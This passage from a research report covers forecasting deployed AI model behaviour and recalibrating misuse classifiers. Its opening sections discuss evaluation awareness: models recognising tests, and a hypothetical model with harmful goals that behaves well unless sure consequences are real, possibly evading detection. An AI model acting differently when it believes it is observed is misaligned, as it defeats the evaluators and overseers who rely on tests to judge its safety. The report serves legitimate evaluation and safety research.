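Williams and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.2 read records of its own behaviour and classify each as a test or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests.

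They also looked in the model's reasoning for signs that it recognized a test. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of such tests, depending on the type of test, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

Replays are harder to make convincing when the model is an agent, because a coding task can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files and contact other systems. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the responses to these commands, and gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4 judge then compared real and simulated records. It mistook the simulated record for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected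 from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff to forecast the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra. It found signs that the model suspected a test in 9.6% of Astra's replays, 2.8% of replays with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% of the original records. Several models had produced the original records, so part of the difference between the replays and those records may come from the models rather than the replay.

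The same simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to be due to chance. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags after excluding tasks where either model had expressed suspicion of being tested. This is good evidence that suspicion doesn't explain the whole improvement, as long as models write down their suspicions. It's uncertain whether Astra does, because OpenAI found that it controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

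Recognition was much more common in tests designed to provoke deception, where Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Because recognition was so common and testing time so short, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. METR (2026), another outside evaluator, similarly says it could become more concerned if the models that follow GPT-5.6 Sol misbehave much less in tests, because those models may have learned to evade detection.

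Recognizing a test can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is, so analysts can't correct for recognition by adjusting every failure rate in the same direction. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, in a set of safety tests. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the user as testing its abilities than when it described the user as testing its limits.

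In automated alignment tests of ten models, Anthropic found that the models recognized they were being tested less often when the scenarios were more plausible. Training may counteract this, however. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a training run in which recognition rose even though the researchers had filtered out examples of it at an early stage.

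### The safe-to-dangerous shift

Better engineering can't remove every difference between a test and real use. A test of an untrusted model has to be safe, so evaluators limit what the model can affect. A useful deployment gives the model real access to files, networks or money, and therefore some ability to cause harm. Alignment researchers call this difference the safe-to-dangerous shift.

Williams and colleagues face a version of this problem when the model uses tools. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they are trying to predict, but if they simulate those systems, the model might notice. A model with harmful goals wouldn't need to recognise every test, because it could behave well unless it was confident that the consequences were real.

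This would be a mechanism change that no replay could reveal, because the model would behave the same way in every replay. Evaluators also can't directly measure how well an unreleased model tells tests from real use, since that requires observing it in real use. They could build a fake test and a fake deployment and see whether the model can distinguish them. But both have to be safe, so a capable model could correctly conclude that both are tests.

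The argument has less force in ordinary chat, where a reply is only text and GPT-5.2 could barely distinguish replayed conversations from real ones. It has more force for agents with access to important systems, and for models capable enough to check whether their surroundings are real.

As a partial solution, trusted human experts could try, with help from AI tools, to distinguish realistic tests from settings where their actions have real effects. If they can't, a model with roughly human abilities probably can't either. This would be expensive and would offer little reassurance about a model that detects cues that people miss. The experts could also examine only a few settings, whereas a widely used model might encounter a billion and need to find only one that was unmistakably real.

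## Checking the prediction in the new setting and deciding whether to recalibrate

After a release, a developer can compare the forecast with what happened. If the two differ, adjusting the predictor until they match is sometimes right, but it can also hide a change in how people label cases or undo a safeguard that was working.

### Freezing the forecast and labelling a sample

The check has four steps. Most of the research behind them is medical, so using them for misuse classifiers is an inference.

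1. Before release, write the forecast down and stop changing it, as OpenAI did with its failure rates. The record should give the exact version of the predictor, the unit (message, conversation or account), the definition of a harmful case and the expected base rate.
2. After release, draw a random sample from all traffic, including what the classifier did not flag. Reviewers who can't see the scores label it under the same guideline as in the test.
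3. Measure calibration by comparing predicted and observed rates, both overall and within bands of similar scores. Measure discrimination with the AUC.
4. Compare both results with those from the test, and with a list of the known differences between the two settings.

A developer who later adjusts the predictor should still publish the results from before the adjustment. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020), a guide for clinicians, calls those results the only unbiased measure of how well a model generalizes.

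Outsiders can also score a forecast if the developer publishes it. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes "prediction evaluations", in which a developer sees the results of some tests and predicts the results of others without running them. In one version, a regulator asks yes-or-no questions and treats accuracy near 50% as a sign of poor understanding. That standard doesn't work for rare failures, because someone who always answers "no" will be right nearly every time. It is more useful here to apply Chan's other standard and check whether the developer does better than a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size.

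Forecasts stated as probabilities allow a finer score. The Brier score is the average of (f − y)², where f is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For an event with a 10% chance, a forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.09, while forecasts of 0% and 20% both have an expected score of 0.10. Forecasters therefore expect their best score when they give the probability they believe.

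Chan points out that underestimating a model's dangers may do more harm than overestimating them, but that penalising underestimates more heavily would encourage developers to overstate the dangers. It seems better to keep the score neutral and be cautious when making the decision, for example by requiring safeguards at a lower predicted risk.

### Reading the two measures together

By the stability theorem, a change in the mix of causes disturbs either calibration or discrimination and leaves the other alone. The two measures together therefore suggest what has changed:

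| AUC | Calibration | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Shifted | Label shift | Update the base rate |
| Changed | Stable | Covariate shift | Leave the predictor alone |
| Changed | Shifted | Mechanism change | Refit the predictor or withdraw the forecast |
| Stable | Stable | The settings were alike | Don't count this as evidence of robustness |

Each of these readings can be wrong. For example, a stable AUC with shifted calibration can look like label shift when the mechanism has changed. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 1% risk of harm and half have a 5% risk, and a new safeguard prevents half the harm in both groups. The forecasts are now twice as high as the true risks, but the AUC hardly changes, from 0.672 to 0.669. Updating the base rate would give roughly the right probabilities, but only while the safeguard stayed in place.

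A changed AUC with stable calibration is strong evidence against label shift, since Tasche shows that label shift can't change the AUC. The same result is weaker evidence that calibration will hold in later settings. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that under covariate shift, calibration stays the same exactly when the cases given each score have the same average risk in both settings. A predictor can meet that condition by chance in one new product and fail it in the next.

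If both measures have changed, a different mechanism is only one possible explanation. Refitting on the new data would match the prediction to the new setting whatever the cause, but how long the refit stays accurate depends on the cause.

When both measures are stable, the sample may be too small to show a change. With 20 harmful cases and many harmless ones, an AUC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.12, so a fall to 0.70 could easily go unnoticed. With 200 harmful cases, the margin is about 0.04. Even in a large sample, van Amsterdam considers a change in only one measure a stronger sign of robustness than no change in either.

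### Looking for the cause first

In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to adjusting a model as soon as its probabilities turn out wrong. They define reflexive recalibration as any mathematical adjustment made without considering why the model is miscalibrated.

Their main example is a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital A builds it, and Hospital B finds it miscalibrated because the two hospitals grade tissue samples differently. If most hospitals grade as A does, the original model is better for general use, and a version recalibrated at B would be miscalibrated at most of them. If B is about to adopt A's method, the original will soon be the better model at B too.

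They also describe a real case of a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk in new groups of patients. The researchers who built it had recorded family history for everyone, however minor the relative's cancer. In ordinary practice, doctors tend to note only striking cases, so a family history in their records signals more risk. Unlike an adjusted intercept, which helps only the hospital that calculated it, this explanation is useful to every hospital that works from clinical records.

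Swaminathan and colleagues argue from examples and don't test whether finding the cause leads to better predictions. Some of the causes they give are also uncertain. They attribute the same prostate model's errors to changes in biopsy and grading as well as to family history, but don't show how much each contributed. They accept that a full explanation may take more data and expertise than a team has, but think a partial one still helps.

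Finding the cause before recalibrating seems at least as important for misuse classifiers, because companies often change their policies and products. Suppose the observed rate of harmful conversations doubles because reviewers received a stricter guideline. Recalibrating would make the classifier agree with the reviewers, but it would be false to report that misuse had doubled. If the decision is urgent, a developer can apply a temporary correction and record that the cause is still unknown.

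### Four ways to adjust a predictor

The simplest adjustment corrects the predicted odds for a new base rate. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) offers it to hospitals that want to predict antibiotic resistance before laboratory results arrive. The hospital supplies its local resistance rate and needs no labelled patients.

The correction makes forecasts worse if the base rate changed because the inputs did. In the earlier example, two types of task had risks of 10% and 50%. The share of the safer type rose from half to 80%, and the overall rate of harm fell from 30% to 18%. Forecasts of 10% and 50% were still right. A base-rate update would lower them to 5.4% and 34%, which implies an overall rate of 11% when the true rate is 18%. The update counts the change in the mix twice, because the larger share of safer tasks already lowers the average forecast.

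A second method fits both an intercept a and a slope b to labelled cases from the new setting:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The slope corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough, which a base-rate update can't do. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* used this method on a problem much like the one misuse classifiers face. The developers had trained the model on a sample with extra positive cases, so they expected its probabilities to be wrong in ordinary use. They fitted the correction to outcomes from June to October and applied it to predictions from November to April. Testing on later months matters because a correction usually looks better on the data it was fitted to than on new data.

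The third method, reweighting, is for covariate shift. It helps when the predictor is wrong for some inputs that are common in the new setting. The developer can give each old labelled case the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

and refit or recalibrate on the weighted data. This requires unlabelled inputs from the new setting but no new labels. Dong and colleagues note that it becomes unstable when the weights are large. For example, suppose students wrote 10 of 1,000 old conversations but write half of the new ones. Each of those 10 gets a weight of 50, and the rest get about 0.5. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 40, so the 1,000 labels are worth only about 40.

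Full refitting re-estimates the effect of every input. It can correct for a changed mechanism, but it needs about as much labelled data as building a new model.

| Method | Data from the new setting | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate update | The new base rate | Only the base rate changed |
| Intercept and slope | Labelled cases, both harmful and harmless | The errors follow a straight line in log-odds |
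| Reweighting | Unlabelled inputs | P(Y \| X) is unchanged, and the old data cover the new inputs |
| Full refitting | A large labelled set | The new setting will stay as it is |

When harm is rare, the number of harmful cases limits every method that uses new labels. Even a base rate estimated from 100 harmful cases has a margin of error of about 20%, and with 10 cases the margin is about 60%. A correction based on so few cases can add more error than it removes. *Predictive case control designs for modification learning* (2020) therefore suggests first testing whether the original model is calibrated well enough, and trying recalibration before re-estimating individual effects.

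### A test for the average error

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, give a simple rule for deciding when an old calibration still applies. They studied AI judges, which are models that score other models' replies cheaply but not always correctly. On a small set of replies with trusted scores, they fit a function f that converts the judge's score S, and other features X such as the reply's length, into an estimate of the trusted score Y. For each new policy (a particular model with particular instructions), they then test whether

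E[Y − f(S, X)] = 0

The quantity in brackets is the residual, which is the error of a single estimate. If the average residual isn't zero, the estimated average quality of that policy is wrong by that amount. The developer should then recalibrate with labels from that policy, or make no claim about its level of quality. The paper recommends 50 to 200 trusted labels per policy.

They tried this on 4,961 prompts and five policies, using GPT-5 for the trusted scores. A calibration fitted to one policy passed the test for three others, including a much larger model. It failed for a policy designed to give unhelpful answers, where the average residual was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every policy received the same prompts, so comparing inputs would not have revealed the problem. The estimates still ranked the unhelpful policy last, so the developer could report its rank but not its average score.

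The test can't detect errors that cancel, for example if the estimates are too high for long replies and too low for short ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately within each tenth of the score range. GPT-5's scores are also a model's judgements, not people's, so the experiment shows only that the test can detect disagreement with GPT-5.

Rare harm is a more serious problem. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of containing none. A forecast ten times too high would predict only 0.2 harmful conversations in the sample, so finding none wouldn't contradict even that forecast.

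Another of their experiments supports the causal account. They changed the share of positive cases in the calibration data while the test data stayed at about 51% positive. When the calibration share was 30% or 70%, the converted scores were off by 0.14 on average, while estimates based on sensitivity and specificity stayed within 0.007, as expected under label shift. When the shares matched, the converted scores were more accurate, with a typical error of 0.009 versus 0.032. The better method therefore depends on whether the developer expects the base rate to change.

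### What a clean result is worth

Evaluators often test for a rare harm and find no cases. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change anyone's mind. If each prompt independently produces harm with probability p, the chance of no harm in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To compare a higher rate p₁ with a lower rate p₀, divide the two chances:

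Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

This is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds in favour of the higher rate by Λ gives the odds after the clean result.

With 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, a clean result has a 59% chance if the rate is 0.001 and a 77% chance if it is 0.0005, so the ratio of the two chances is 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%. If the rates were 0.01 and 0.005 instead, 458 clean prompts would be enough to bring the ratio down to 0.1 and that probability down to 9%.

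Kaur gives the number of clean prompts needed to shift the odds by various factors:

| Rates compared | Twofold | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

Each row needs about ten times as many prompts as the one above. Part of the difficulty is that the rates being compared differ only by a factor of two. Detecting a tenfold shift, from 0.1% to 0.01%, would take about 2,560 clean prompts.

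If 520 prompts produce no harm, we can also say with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. That limit may be useful for a common failure, but it barely helps us tell whether a catastrophic one occurs once in 10,000 prompts or once in a million.

These figures apply to independent prompts, but benchmarks often contain many versions of the same request. If prompts come in groups of m with a correlation of ρ between results in a group, the effective number of prompts is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

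Skilled testers can do far better than a fixed list. In Kaur's hypothetical example, an expert campaign would draw out a dangerous capability 90% of the time if the model had it, and would appear to succeed 10% of the time if it didn't. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. To measure the 90% rate, developers would have to try the same procedure on a model known to have the capability, which they rarely report doing.

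Testing more prompts can't solve the problem of a changed setting. The 0.57% limit applies only to traffic like the test prompts. Kaur shows that without an assumption linking the test prompts to deployment traffic, a clean test puts no limit on the harm rate in deployment. A random sample of live traffic avoids this problem for the period it covers.

### Labelling more of the high scores

A random sample of live traffic wastes most of the reviewers' time if harm is rare. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, reviewers would label about 10,000 conversations for each harmful one they found. With the classifier from the earlier example, 10,000 flagged conversations would contain about 94 harmful ones.

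Developers can therefore label high scores more often, provided that they record each conversation's chance of selection, e, and correct for it:

estimated number of harmful conversations = Σ y / e

The sum runs over the labelled conversations, with y = 1 for a harmful one and 0 for a harmless one. If reviewers label one in five high-scoring conversations, each harmful one they find counts as five. The same weights apply to calibration and the AUC. Landesberg and Narayan use a more precise version, which corrects the predictor's own total using the weighted residuals.

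Every conversation must have some chance of being selected for review. If reviewers never look at low-scoring conversations, no weighting can account for the harmful ones among them. But even a large sample of low-scoring conversations may give a poor estimate. Suppose a million conversations include 100 harmful ones, of which the classifier misses five. Reviewers label every conversation it flagged and a random 10,000 of the roughly 990,000 it didn't. They will probably find none of the five and conclude that the classifier misses nothing. If they find one, it counts as 99, because each sampled conversation represents 99 unflagged ones, and the estimated number of harmful conversations rises from 95 to 194.

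With weighted sampling, we therefore need only a few labels to estimate how many flags are right, but we still need many to estimate how much harm the classifier misses.

### Safeguards that make their own forecasts look wrong

A prediction of harm often triggers an action to prevent it. If the action works, the prediction looks too high. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the blood pressure doesn't fall, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

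Recalibrating on those outcomes would make the model estimate the wrong risk. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. The first model estimates the probability of the outcome given the inputs. A model fitted after the first one is in use estimates that probability given the inputs and what people did in response to the first model's scores. If the new model then replaces the old one, people respond differently, and its estimates are wrong.

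Suppose accounts with a certain pattern of use have a 40% chance of causing harm in a month if nobody intervenes. The company restricts every account with a score above 20%, which cuts the chance to 5%. A developer sees that only 5% of these accounts caused harm and lowers their scores to 5%. The company stops restricting them, and 40% cause harm the next month. The developer then raises the scores, and the cycle repeats.

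Liley and colleagues prove that repeated updating of this kind can leave the predictions swinging permanently between two values. If people respond more gradually to the scores, the predictions may instead settle at a value in between. The scores then match the observed outcomes, but they describe the risk under partial protection, not the risk of leaving an account alone. The proofs assume that the underlying risks and people's responses to each score stay fixed. If attackers adapted, the effects of updating would be harder to predict.

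A safeguard that acts only on high scores complicates the two-measure check. It makes harm less common among those scores, so it can lower the AUC as well as shift calibration. Both measures then correctly indicate a mechanism change, but the change is the safeguard itself, so it would be a mistake to refit the predictor and use the result to decide whom to restrict.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, deploying it hasn't changed the outcomes it predicts, so it is useless for making decisions. If a forecast of harm triggers a safeguard and the harm still occurs at the predicted rate, the safeguard probably isn't working.

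One remedy that Liley and colleagues discuss is a hold-out group, for which nobody acts on the scores. This would show the risk without intervention, but a company can't responsibly leave people free to seek help with a biological weapon just to measure what they do. A more practical option is to check the classifier against something the safeguard doesn't change, such as investigators' judgement of the user's intent at the start of the conversation. The company would then estimate the safeguard's effect on harm separately. Over time the safeguard may affect the investigators' judgement too, because users who meet it learn to hide their intent.

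### A worked report

A hypothetical company has a classifier that scores conversations low, medium or high for intent to attack computer systems. Investigators establish the user's intent partly from account records, so the prediction is mostly anticausal. Half the test conversations were harmful. Of these, 80% scored high, 15% medium and 5% low. Of the harmless ones, 1% scored high, 9% medium and 90% low. The AUC was 0.96.

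The company expected 1% of conversations to be harmful in its chatbot and in a product for security students. Before release, it corrected the test probabilities to that base rate and froze them. In the first month, the chatbot had 100,000 conversations, and the investigators labelled 5,500:

| Score | Conversations | Labelled | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful in total | Forecast share | Observed share |
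|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,580 | 500 | 310 | 1,600 | 45% | 62% |
| Medium | 9,120 | 1,000 | 33 | 301 | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Low | 88,300 | 4,000 | 5 | 110 | 0.06% | 0.13% |

The weighted total is about 2,011 harmful conversations, or 2.0% of the traffic, with a margin of about 0.2 percentage points. The AUC is still 0.96, but only five harmful conversations turned up among the low scores, and the uncertainty in that count alone means the AUC could be from about 0.92 to 0.98.

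In all three bands, the observed odds are about twice the forecast odds, which is the pattern label shift would produce. The company confirms that the investigators' guideline hasn't changed and that no new safeguard affected the labels. It then updates the base rate to 2% and plans to test the corrected probabilities on the second month's conversations.

The product for students gives a different result. A weighted sample puts the base rate at 1%, as forecast, so updating the base rate would change nothing. Yet only 7.5% of high-scoring conversations are harmful, compared with a forecast of 45%, and the AUC has fallen to 0.89. The classifier does worse here because students ask for attack code as part of their coursework, which has raised the share of harmless conversations that score high from 1% to 10%. The company withdraws the probabilities for this product and starts collecting labels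 to refit the classifier.

The company also has a new coding agent, for which it has labelled only 520 random sessions and found no harmful ones. Its report makes these claims:

| Setting | What the company may claim | What it may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | About 2.0% of the first month's conversations were harmful, and the classifier ranked them about as well as in the test | That the corrected probabilities will hold if users change how they write |
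| Student product | High scores are worth reviewing first, and about 7.5% of them are harmful | Any probability from the original forecast |
| Coding agent | With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.57% of sessions like those sampled are harmful | That the classifier works on these sessions, or that misuse is as rare as 1 in 10,000 |

The company can't claim anything about damage in any of the three settings, because the investigators labelled what users intended rather than what happened to their targets. The report also sets a date for the next check. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* says that every prediction model has an expiration date, though it is usually implicit.
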